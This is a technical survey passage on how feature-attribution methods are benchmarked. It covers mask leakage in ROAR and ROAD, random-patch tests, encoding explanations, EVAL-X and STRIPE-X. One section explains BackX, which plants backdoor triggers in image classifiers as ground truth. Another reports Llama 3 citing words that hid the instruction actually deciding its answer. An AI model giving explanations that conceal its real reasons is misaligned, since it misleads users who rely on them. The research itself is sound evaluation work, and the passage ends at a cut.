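Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right side of an image. Suppose both are equally likely, the background is a plain wall, and an attribution method always marks the half with the object. Replacing this half with black removes the object and leaves only empty wall visible in both classes. But the black half is always on the side where the object was, so a retrained classifier is right every time. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives a perfect attribution method the worst possible score.

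To separate the two sources of information, let M be the mask and x′ the image after replacement. The chain rule of information theory states that two variables together provide the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. One can start with either variable:

I(x′,M;C) = I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M)

I(x′,M;C) = I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′)

The left sides are the same, so the right sides are equal, which gives the identity of Rong and colleagues:

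I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

They call the left side the evaluation outcome. It is the class information available to the retrained classifier, which receives only x′. On the right, the feature information I(C;x′|M) is what the masked image adds about the class once the mask is known. The mask information I(C;M) is what the mask provides on its own. The last term, the mitigator, is what the mask adds once the masked image is known. They define class information leakage as occurring when the mask information is greater than the mitigator.

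In the example, the mask determines the class, so the mask information is 1 bit. The visible half adds no information, and neither does the mask once the black half is seen. The total is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Filling the masked area with matching wall instead of black makes x′ an empty wall in both classes, so the outcome is 0 bits. The mask information is still 1 bit, but the mitigator is now also 1 bit, because someone looking at the empty wall would learn the class if they were also shown the mask. A retrained classifier can only guess, so the perfect method is scored correctly.

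The table adds two worse attribution methods. One hides the wrong half in 10% of images, whichever side the object is on, and the other hides the wrong half in every image. All values are in bits.

| Half that the method hides | Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the object | Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the object | Matching wall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
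| The object in 90% of images | Black | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 |
| The object in 90% of images | Matching wall | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Always the empty half | Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always the empty half | Matching wall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three methods get the same score when the masked area is filled with black, but when it is filled with matching wall, they score 0, 0.1 and 1 bit, which is the correct order.

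The outcome itself, measured with a replacement that does not reveal the mask, is a better target for a benchmark than the feature information, which Rong and colleagues say it should estimate. In practice, their remedy measures this outcome. In the table, the worst method leaves the object in full view, yet its feature information is 0, as it is for the perfect method, because the mask has already determined the class. The last row also counts as leakage by their definition, although the classifier simply sees the object.

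Leakage instead raises a method's score when a benchmark removes the least relevant pixels first, because high accuracy then counts in the method's favour. Rong and colleagues imagine a method that hides pixels from the top down in one class and from the bottom up in the other. A retrained classifier would always be right, and the method would get a perfect LeRF score without identifying any evidence. Explainers that learn to select features can end up encoding the class in a similar way.

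### Replacements that reveal or conceal the mask

The table's black and matching walls illustrate two limiting cases. In the first, which Rong and colleagues call invertible imputation, x′ determines both the mask and the values of the visible pixels, so H(M|x′) = 0. The mitigator always lies between 0 and H(M|x′), so it is also 0, and all the mask information counts towards the outcome. Any fill value that never occurs in real pixels has this effect.

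The other case is minimally revealing imputation. Here the masked image and the mask are independent within each class, so I(x′;M|C) = 0, and nearly independent overall, so I(x′;M) ≈ 0. The leakage then disappears because

I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′) = I(x′;M) − I(x′;M|C) ≈ 0

Rong and colleagues acknowledge that complete independence is usually impossible. If the masked image and the mask both depend on the class, they must share some information about it. In the last row of the table, each determines the class, so they share 1 bit no matter how well the new piece of wall matches.

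*Hide&Seek* (2026), a paper on networks that learn to select features, proposes replacing the hidden features with values drawn from their distribution given the visible ones. The masked inputs would then have the same distribution as the originals, so no classifier could tell them apart. However, the derivation assumes that the set of hidden features is fixed, whereas an attribution method chooses it after seeing the input.

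An example with a single feature shows the difference. Suppose the feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equals the class, and a method hides it only when it is 1. There are no other features to condition on, so the replacement is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. After masking, the feature is 1 in a quarter of cases instead of half. Every remaining 1 is a replacement for a hidden 1, so a retrained classifier can correctly predict class 1 whenever the masked feature is 1.

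Even if the replacement for a masked region is undetectable, it can restore the evidence the mask removed. In-painting does this when a generator, given an empty wall on the right, paints an object on the left.

### Classifying images from masks alone

Rong and colleagues measured the leakage on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. For each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on the binary masks, without pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

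Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate, predicting the class with 80% accuracy requires at least 1.97 of these bits. The masks alone therefore contained more than half of the information about the class.

This is a problem only if a classifier can infer the mask from the masked image. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify the replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the replacement was the average colour. ROAR usually uses this replacement, so its masking is close to the invertible case.

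The retrained networks also seem to have used the leaked information. When the average colour replaced the 10% of pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, retrained networks reached 74.9% accuracy, and when it replaced the top 50%, they reached 75.0%. When Rong and colleagues instead estimated the missing pixels from their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect, accuracy was 69.7% with the top 10% replaced and 67.5% with the top 50% replaced.

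Both replacements left the same pixels visible, and the estimated pixels add nothing that a network could not, in principle, calculate from the visible pixels and the mask. The lower accuracy must therefore be due to the better concealed mask, unless the estimated pixels were harder to learn from for some other reason.

### Noisy linear replacement and ROAD

Noisy linear imputation estimates missing pixels from their neighbours, relying on the similarity of nearby pixels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The method replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12. If some of the neighbours are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so a program solves all the equations together.

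Suppose an image is dark (0.2) on the left and light (0.8) on the right, and two missing pixels a and b lie next to each other on either side of the border. Three direct neighbours of a are dark and the fourth is b, while two of its diagonal neighbours are dark and two are light. The equations are

a = (3 × 0.2 + b)/6 + (2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8)/12

b = (3 × 0.8 + a)/6 + (2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8)/12

and the solution is a = 0.37 and b = 0.63. The border is fainter than before but still visible. Finally, the method adds a little random noise to the estimates, so that a network cannot recognize them as exact averages.

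Rong and colleagues then compared the rankings of the eight attribution methods under MoRF and LeRF. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, the correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without, so the choice of removal order could completely change the ranking. Noisy linear replacement raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

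One reversal in the retrained results fits the leakage explanation particularly well. With the average colour as the replacement, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four versions under MoRF and the best under LeRF. A mask that reveals the class would have this effect because it raises accuracy in both tests, which worsens the MoRF score and improves the LeRF score. With noisy linear replacement, the same method was the best of the four in both tests.

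Retraining also became less important. The correlation between the rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 for LeRF. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). On the same hardware, evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

### How far the remedy works

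Noisy linear replacement makes the mask harder, but not impossible, to detect. Rong and colleagues also tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to fill in missing pixels, which concealed the mask better. Both tests removed randomly scattered pixels, whose neighbours are often visible. Attribution methods may instead remove a whole object, and averaging across such a large hole produces a smooth patch. The patch's texture could reveal its outline, so the published detection rates may underestimate the remaining leakage.

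If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF, the two orders should agree most when the replacement conceals the mask best. The full set of correlations between them does not follow this pattern.

| Replacement | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
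| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN produced much less agreement than noisy linear replacement. This could be because the GAN sometimes adds new features, such as patterns on a dog's coat, which themselves affect the score. On Food-101, both replacements improved agreement when the model was retrained and reduced it when it was not. ROAD does not retrain the model, so its two removal orders agreed less on this dataset than they did with the average colour. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves on Food-101 were often so close together that small differences could change the ranking.

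In the columns without retraining, the classifier has never seen a masked image, so it cannot have learned which holes go with which class. At most, it may recognize a hole whose outline resembles a familiar object. The improvement from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 is therefore more likely due to inputs looking more like the training data than to reduced leakage.

Greater consistency does not prove greater correctness, because two tests can agree by sharing a bias. On CIFAR-10, ROAD's LeRF ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the ordinary MoRF test, which fills in the average colour and does not retrain the model, but only 0.58 with ROAD's own MoRF ranking. Judging by agreement would therefore favour the ordinary test, despite its known problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

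MoRF and LeRF also measure different things, as the film review with both "terrible" and "awful" showed, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between them may not be desirable. They compared only eight methods, all variants of the same two, so the correlations might differ for a more varied selection.

Some later papers use the name ROAD for a weaker test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents ROAD as a way to reduce leakage but runs it "with a fixed imputer". If this means a constant replacement value, as it usually does, the test omits the part of ROAD that hides the mask.

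### Masks drawn at random

Another solution is to use masks whose shape cannot reveal the class. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each image into 16 patches and delete one at a time, regardless of what the attribution method has marked. They record how much each deletion lowers the class logit, add up the attribution values in each patch, and calculate the rank correlation between the logit drops and the attribution sums. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the average of this correlation over all test images.

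Suppose that deleting each of four patches in turn lowers the logit by 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and that their attribution sums are 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. The attribution method ranks the second and third patches in the wrong order, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.8.

Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on ImageNet with one random patch deleted from half of the images, so that it is trained on deleted patches in the same proportion as in the test. Because the patch's position doesn't depend on the image or its class, H(M|C) = H(M) and the mask information I(C;M) is 0. The deleted patch is clearly visible, so the mitigator is also 0, and the outcome equals the feature information. As in F-Fidelity, one fine-tuned network can be used for every attribution method.

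On a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with random reference images scored 0.255, the highest among methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.196. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797. It probably scored higher partly because it combines evidence from small local regions, so deleting one patch removes little besides that patch's own contribution.

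Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients worsened its score from 0.196 to 0.049. Rong and colleagues had ranked the same combination first among the Integrated Gradients versions, and attributed its poor ROAR result to leakage. The two studies used different images and scores, so they do not directly contradict each other, but removing leakage did not settle whether SmoothGrad helps.

The ranking barely changed when Hesse and colleagues replaced the constant colour with noise or blur (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96) or repeated the fine-tuning with other random seeds. Omitting the fine-tuning changed it more, but the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.89. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM was clearly ahead of Integrated Gradients with random references, by 0.342 to 0.261.

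Zero leakage holds for the position of the mask alone, but a classifier can still combine the position with the visible pixels. If a random half is black in the left-right example and the visible right half is empty, a fine-tuned classifier can use the empty half as evidence that the object is on the left. It would be correct whichever half was missing, so the logit might hardly fall and neither half would seem important. This is unlikely to matter much when one patch in 16 is masked, but the fine-tuned network may still use evidence that the original one did not use. Hesse and colleagues found only small differences between the two networks. The average change in class probability was 0.049 for the ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between two different types of network.

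Random masks also limit what the benchmark can test. It does not measure how well a method ranks pixels within a patch, and with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to distinguish. If two patches contain the same evidence, deleting either one may have little effect, so both appear unimportant. Above all, the benchmark never runs the classifier on the parts that an explanation selects. It can therefore support an attribution method's ranking of patches, but not the claim that a particular mask is enough to preserve a prediction.

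### Planted triggers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, instead planted evidence at known locations. Their benchmark, BackX, uses a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to one target class. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but predicts the target class whenever the trigger is present. On CIFAR-10, a half-transparent trigger worked on 100% of test images, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

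An attribution method then explains why the network assigns an image x̃ with the trigger to the target class. Let S be 1 for the top k% of pixels in this explanation and 0 elsewhere. BackX restores these pixels from the clean image x:

x̂ = x̃⊙(1−S) + x⊙S

If the method has found the trigger, the restored image x̂ no longer contains it, and the network should predict the original class again. Yang and colleagues measure how often the network still predicts the target class and what share of the trigger's pixels the method found. A third score measures whether the target class's logit falls and the true class's logit recovers. It guards against methods that resemble adversarial attacks, which may suppress the target class without restoring the true one.

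Methods based on gradients or on Integrated Gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, whose coarse heatmaps cannot follow a fine pattern. Gradient-based methods led on CIFAR-10, and those based on Integrated Gradients led on traffic signs. SmoothGrad, which did badly with random patches, was among the best at locating the trigger. But Yang and colleagues had used the same benchmark and datasets to choose each family's settings, such as whether to ignore the sign of the attributions. The results therefore show how well the methods can do after tuning, and some might compare less favourably on new data.

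Yang and colleagues claim that the leakage from S to the target class is "negligible, if any", because the restored pixels come from the clean image and contain no information about that class. This is plausible when the trigger covers only part of the picture, because the clean and triggered images are identical elsewhere and restoring pixels there leaves no trace of the mask. BackX also doesn't train a network on restored images, so no network could have learned what the masks reveal.

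Yang and colleagues' formal argument is weaker. They conclude that leakage is small if I(S;C) is small, but they never measure it. They could do so by training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. A partly restored trigger can also have a shape that depends on S and that the network has never seen, and Yang and colleagues concede that BackX does not completely remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

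The trigger's known location may also be only a rough guide to which pixels the network uses. A network might need only a corner of a clearly visible trigger, and an attribution method that marked just that corner would then be correct but have low recall. This could help explain why making the trigger more visible did not make it easier for the attribution methods to locate, although Yang and colleagues attribute the result to how easily the network learns a clear trigger.

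BackX can show whether a method finds one artificial pattern in a network manipulated to respond to it. Ordinary evidence, such as the shape of a bird's beak, is more varied and often overlaps with other evidence. Backdoored networks may also process images differently in their hidden layers, and Yang and colleagues leave the effect on attributions to future work.

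## Explanations that encode the prediction in their choice of features

A retraining benchmark lets a new classifier learn the class from the shape of the masks. Some explanation methods contain such a classifier from the start, because they train two networks together. The first, the selector, looks at the whole input and chooses a few features. The second, the predictor, receives only those features, with a special value in place of the rest, and predicts the label. With C for the label and m for the selector's mask, training maximizes

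E[log q(C | x⊙m) − λR(m)]

where q is the predictor's probability and R grows with the number of visible features. INVASE has this penalty, and L2X, a similar method, fixes the number of features in advance. Both are fast, since a trained selector explains a new input in a single pass. But as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out, the predictor can use the choice of features instead of their values.

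For example, let two features be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Either feature alone carries 0 bits of information about the label. A selector can still show the first feature whenever the label is 1 and the second whenever it is 0. The predictor learns this code and is always right, although half of the input is hidden. A user who sees "first feature = 0" beside the prediction 1 would wrongly take the 0 as evidence for class 1.

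### Why one feature can be enough

L2X similarly selected one pixel per image on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The pixel often came from the black background, yet the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel alone.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards encoding the prediction in the choice of features. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution shows at most one feature. The proof relies on counting masks. With D features and at most one visible, there are D + 1 possible masks, including the empty one. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the selector has 785 such masks for ten classes. It can classify the image itself and pass on the answer through its choice of mask, and showing more pixels would only increase the penalty.

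The code can also express uncertainty. Two visible pixels allow 307,721 masks, and each can stand for a different list of class probabilities.

Joint training also tends to hide features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features and give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The predictor can infer the troponin result from whether the selector shows it the scan or the X-ray. The selector can therefore omit troponin to reduce the penalty without losing accuracy, but the doctor then doesn't learn that troponin mattered.

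### EVAL-X

To evaluate such explanations, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor without using the selector's choices. Their program, EVAL-X, independently keeps each feature of a training example visible with probability 1/2, and trains the predictor to give the true label a high probability from the visible features. It then freezes the predictor, gives it the features that an explanation method selected on test data, and averages the log-probability of the true label.

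The random masks are independent of the input and the label, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. For any fixed set of features v, the average log-probability is highest when the prediction equals P(C | x_v), the true label distribution given the values in v. In the coin example, each label has probability ½ whichever feature is visible, so EVAL-X gives a score of −1 bit, the same as guessing.

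The score has a simple relation to entropy. Let Z be everything the explanation conveys, that is, the values and the choice of features. With D for the KL divergence,

EVAL-X = −H(C|Z) − E[D(P(C|Z) ‖ P(C|x_v))]

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the whole explanation is known. The second deducts the information about the label that the choice of features adds to their values. If the choice adds nothing, the deduction is 0 and EVAL-X + H(C) equals the mutual information I(Z;C). In the coin example, Z determines the label, so the first term is 0 and the deduction is 1 bit.

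When the labels come from a dataset, EVAL-X measures evidence in the data. Replacing them with samples from a classifier's predictions makes it measure evidence about that classifier's output instead.

The random masks cause a practical problem for large inputs. In a 784-pixel image, a mask usually leaves between 362 and 422 pixels visible, so the predictor almost never trains on an image with one visible pixel. Its score for a one-pixel explanation is therefore an extrapolation from images with far more visible pixels. Drawing the number of visible pixels first, and then the pixels themselves, would make small selections more common in training.

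Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on three generated datasets with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but ranked the explanation methods almost identically. Only L2X and INVASE switched places, on one dataset where their EVAL-X scores differed by 0.002. One mask in 186 left exactly one feature visible, so the test does not establish whether EVAL-X is accurate when only one pixel out of 784 is visible.

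### REAL-X

REAL-X applies the same idea to training the selector. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and the selector has to choose features whose values are informative to that predictor. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization procedure but trains both networks jointly. The table shows the results on MNIST, where a model given all pixels reached 97.8%.

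| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

For L2X, EVAL-X was barely better than a random guess among ten digits. But the comparison used each method's setting with the fewest pixels that kept its own predictor within 5% of the full model. This rule favours settings where encoding works best, and L2X might have done better under EVAL-X with 50 pixels than with one. REAL-X also has an advantage because its selector trains with the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses to score it.

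The generated datasets provide more independent evidence because the relevant features are known. REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29. The rankings show that REAL-X's selections made medical sense, but not that the network relied on the same regions as the radiologists.

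### Attributions calculated for the true label

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM calculate a separate attribution for each class, so the user has to choose a class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that choosing the true label can make a few features appear more predictive than the whole input.

In the counterexample, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always ½, and the probability that the label is 1 is (x₁ + x₂)/2. The method shows x₁ when it supports the true label and x₂ when it does not. If x₁ is 0.2, the full input gives label 1 a probability of 0.35 and label 0 a probability of 0.65. When the label is 0, the method shows x₁, and the true label still gets 0.65. When the label is 1, the method shows x₂, which raises the true label's probability from 0.35 to 0.5. The selected feature never gives the true label a lower probability than the full input does,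 and often gives it a higher one. The average log-probability of the true label is −0.79 bits with one feature and −0.94 bits with both.

An explanation of a hospital note could have the same problem. Jethani and colleagues imagine a patient whose notes imply a 55% risk of readmission. If the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain", the risk may appear to be 80%.

A method that uses only the input cannot produce such a gain on average, because its explanation is a processed version of the input, and processing cannot add information about the label. The same is true of attributions calculated for the predicted class, since that class is also a function of the input. In individual cases, they can still make the predicted class look too likely by hiding features that are evidence against it.

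The 2023 study tested seven class-specific methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. It revealed the most relevant features step by step and used a predictor trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X. When the attributions were for the true label, many methods did better with some of the features visible than with all of them, on all three datasets.

Estimation error in the predictor could also produce this result. To estimate the size of that error, Jethani and colleagues used two methods of their own, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which are designed to preserve the whole label distribution and don't have access to the true label. Their scores also slightly exceeded the full-input score in places, which only estimation error can explain. The excess was smaller than for the class-specific methods, so leakage probably caused most of the difference.

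When the class-specific methods used the predicted class instead, neither group was clearly better. REAL-X narrowly led on heart recordings (−0.068, versus −0.069 for Grad-CAM), FastSHAP-KL led on retinal photographs, and LIME and a SHAP variant led on discharge notes.

### Two definitions from 2024

The selector in the coin example needs no access to the true label, because it can calculate the label from the input. A definition of its fault therefore has to concern what the choice of features reveals. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, write E_v = 1 if the method selects the set v, and E_v = 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, with positive probability, it shows a set v and values x_v for which the label depends on E_v even when those values are known:

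P(C | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(C | x_v)

In the coin example, the left side is 1 for the correct label and the right side is ½. An explanation encodes only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the method would select v, and resolving that doubt changes the label probabilities. A method that always shows the same features therefore never encodes, even if those features are useless.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define label leakage in almost the same way. A selector leaks the label if learning that it chose the selected features changes the label distribution given their values. Because E_v has only two values, the absence of leakage is equivalent to the independence that Puli and colleagues require, apart from events of probability zero. "Label leakage" thus has a wider meaning here than in the 2023 paper, where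 the attribution method had access to the true label.

They also define feature leakage, which occurs when the choice reveals something about the *hidden* features that the visible values do not. In their example, the label is the sum of two coin flips, and the selector uses a different pattern for each input:

| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature = 1 | 2 |
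| 0, 1 | second feature = 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature = 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

Anyone who knows the selector's rule can recover the label and both features from each pattern, even though the selector hides five of the eight values.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. Their method, SUWR, satisfies this condition by revealing features in sequence. It must choose the first feature without looking at the input, and each later one using only the features already revealed. It can never hide a revealed feature, because the final selection would then depend on a value the user cannot see.

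### One example for all the definitions

The troponin case has a simple equivalent with three coin flips: a, b and a switch s. The label equals a if s = 1 and b if s = 0. Puli and colleagues use this example both as stated and with a label that is wrong 10% of the time. A fourth coin d, which has no effect on the label, helps distinguish the definitions. The table compares five explanations, with all numbers in bits. The ROAR column gives the information about the label that remains after the benchmark removes the selected features, so 0 is best.

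| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Left for ROAR | Encoding (φ) | Feature leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always s | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Always a | −0.81 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| a if d = 1, b if d = 0 | −0.81 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| a if s = 1, b if s = 0 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.31 | yes |
| s, plus a or b as s determines | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The fourth explanation encodes the prediction in its choice of feature. The value it shows always equals the label, but a user who sees a = 1 cannot tell why, since a = 1 on its own makes label 1 only 75% likely. ROAR gives it the same perfect result as the fifth explanation, which also reveals the switch.

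EVAL-X does rank the fifth explanation first. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, because its visible values predict the label as well as the whole input does. But if the explanation may show only one feature, it cannot reach that score, and the encoding explanation scores highest because it shows a exactly when a happens to be right.

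REAL-X optimizes this score, so it has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on data with a similar switch, its selections matched the encoding pattern on at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X always found the control flow feature in the 2021 experiments, but there it could select several features.

The third explanation has feature leakage but no label leakage. Its choice of features reveals the hidden coin d, but d is unrelated to the label, so the explanation does not encode. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated. The example shows that this holds only if the leaked feature provides information about the label that the visible values do not.

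SUWR could produce the fifth explanation by revealing s first and then a or b. If it could reveal only one feature, it would have to choose that feature before seeing any of the input, and could do no better than always revealing a. Therefore, no one-feature method without leakage can achieve the encoding explanation's advantage of about 0.4 bits.

### STRIPE-X

The column φ in the table is a measure that Puli and colleagues introduce to quantify encoding. It is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the visible values, and it is 0 exactly when the explanation does not encode. Their score subtracts it from EVAL-X with a weight α:

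STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ

The encoding explanation in the table scores −0.42 − 0.31α. It falls below "always a" once α exceeds about 1.3 and below "always s" once α exceeds about 1.9. An explanation without encoding cannot score below −H(C), which is −1 bit here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

Puli and colleagues conclude that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one if α is large enough. However, the α in their proof depends on the explanation. A method might use an unrelated feature to choose between showing the entire input, in 99% of cases, and using the encoding pattern from the table, in the other 1%. This method is encoding by definition, but its φ is so small that the method scores above −0.02 bits even with α = 20, the value used in their experiments. The non-encoding explanation "always s" scores lower, at −1 bit.

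This ranking seems right, since the first method nearly always shows everything and s alone gives no information about the label. A yes-or-no definition of encoding is useful for finding the fault, but it doesn't justify ranking every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

In practice, φ also has to be estimated with a trained model. Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of two coloured patches and two photographs, each of a cat or a dog, where the colour determines which photograph gives the label. They used natural logarithms, so guessing scores −0.69. An explanation that showed the photograph that gives the label but hid the colour had an EVAL-X score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same photograph. With STRIPE-X, the first explanation's score fell to −0.87, while the score for always showing the same photograph stayed at −0.61.

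The difference between −0.41 and −0.87 implies an estimate of 0.023 for φ. If the two colours are equally likely and each photograph clearly shows its animal, the true value is 0.216, about nine times as large. With α = 5 instead of 20, the encoding explanation would still have ranked higher. Puli and colleagues chose an α that separated known cases of encoding from known cases without it, which makes the correct order in this test less surprising.

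They also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model. Each artificial review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt asked the model to predict the sentiment and to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The score was −2.78, far below −0.69. Here the fault is also visible without a score. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, the model selected "hollow". When the reversal was added, it selected "resplendent".

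### A selector that tries to deceive

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an opponent to discourage encoding. One selector, Merlin, shows part of the input to a classifier, Arthur, to help him find the correct class. A second selector, Morgana, shows him part of the input to make him choose the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection, and he may answer "don't know".

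Suppose all pictures of boats and islands contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana can then show him the sky in a picture of a boat. To avoid being deceived, Arthur has to reject both sea and sky, and Merlin has to show something that occurs in only one class.

Their measure of success is ε, the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the correct class or Morgana convinces him of the wrong one, assuming that Arthur and Morgana both play as well as possible. In the coin table, ε ranks two of the explanations in the opposite order from EVAL-X. If Merlin always shows a, Arthur can trust a and reject everything else, and he is wrong in the quarter of cases where a differs from the label. If Merlin uses the encoding pattern, Arthur has to trust both a and b. Morgana can then deceive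 him in the half of cases where a and b differ, and a more cautious strategy would not lower ε.

Wäldchen and colleagues connect this game to mutual information through precision. The precision p is the probability that another input with the same visible values has the same class, averaged over Merlin's selections. With H_b for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable,

average mutual information ≥ H(C) − H_b(p)

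The encoding explanation in the table has a precision of 0.75, so the bound is 0.19 bits, which equals the information that a or b alone provides about the label.

The theorem guarantees perfect precision only on some subset that contains at least a share 1 − ε of the data, so precision on the whole dataset can be low even when ε is small. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 images. In one class, six images show one fish each and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other, six images show one fruit each and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails only on the two crowded images, so ε is 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class. The fish and fruits identify the class perfectly only after the two crowded images are removed.

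No one can calculate the best possible Morgana for a large dataset, either. A second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect, but it depends on how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin. If the trained Morgana is too weak, Arthur may look reliable while accepting a code that a stronger one would exploit. The published experiments cover two small datasets.

### Faithfulness to the classifier

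An explanation without encoding can still be wrong about the classifier. In the earlier example of duplicate pixels, the classifier uses only A and ignores its copy B. An explanation that always shows B does not encode the prediction, because it shows the same pixel for every input. B also predicts the classifier's output perfectly, so EVAL-X and STRIPE-X give this explanation the best possible score, even if the labels come from the classifier.

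An explanation can also report a real part of the network's calculation and still encode the prediction. Puli and colleagues construct a network in which one input determines which of two others gets the most attention. An explanation that shows only the input with the most attention does this, because it leaves out the input that determined the selection.

They argue that encoding explanations are unfaithful to the process that produced the *explanation*, since hidden features control it. That process is often separate from the classifier. For a post-hoc method such as LIME, the hidden influence may come from how the method ranks features. If it shows only "terrible" from a film review, that choice also suggests the review had no stronger word of praise. Most methods that examine a whole input before showing part of it can encode to some degree, whether or not the classifier used the words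 they show.

Detecting the error with pixel B requires changing the classifier's input, as the comprehensiveness test does. Its score for B is 0.

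## How many masked queries a reliable attribution needs

Deleting pixel B takes one extra run of the classifier, but ranking 50 image segments takes many more. LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the most popular methods that rely on masked inputs alone, choose most of their masks at random, so with too few runs their attributions change from one attempt to the next. This happens even if the masking causes no missingness bias and adds no edges.

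### Attributions from a regression on masks

Both methods divide the input into d parts. For images, these are usually super-pixels, segments of similar neighbouring pixels. For each mask z (1 for visible segments, 0 for hidden ones), the method runs the classifier once, which counts as one query, and records the output Y. After T queries, it fits the formula

Y ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

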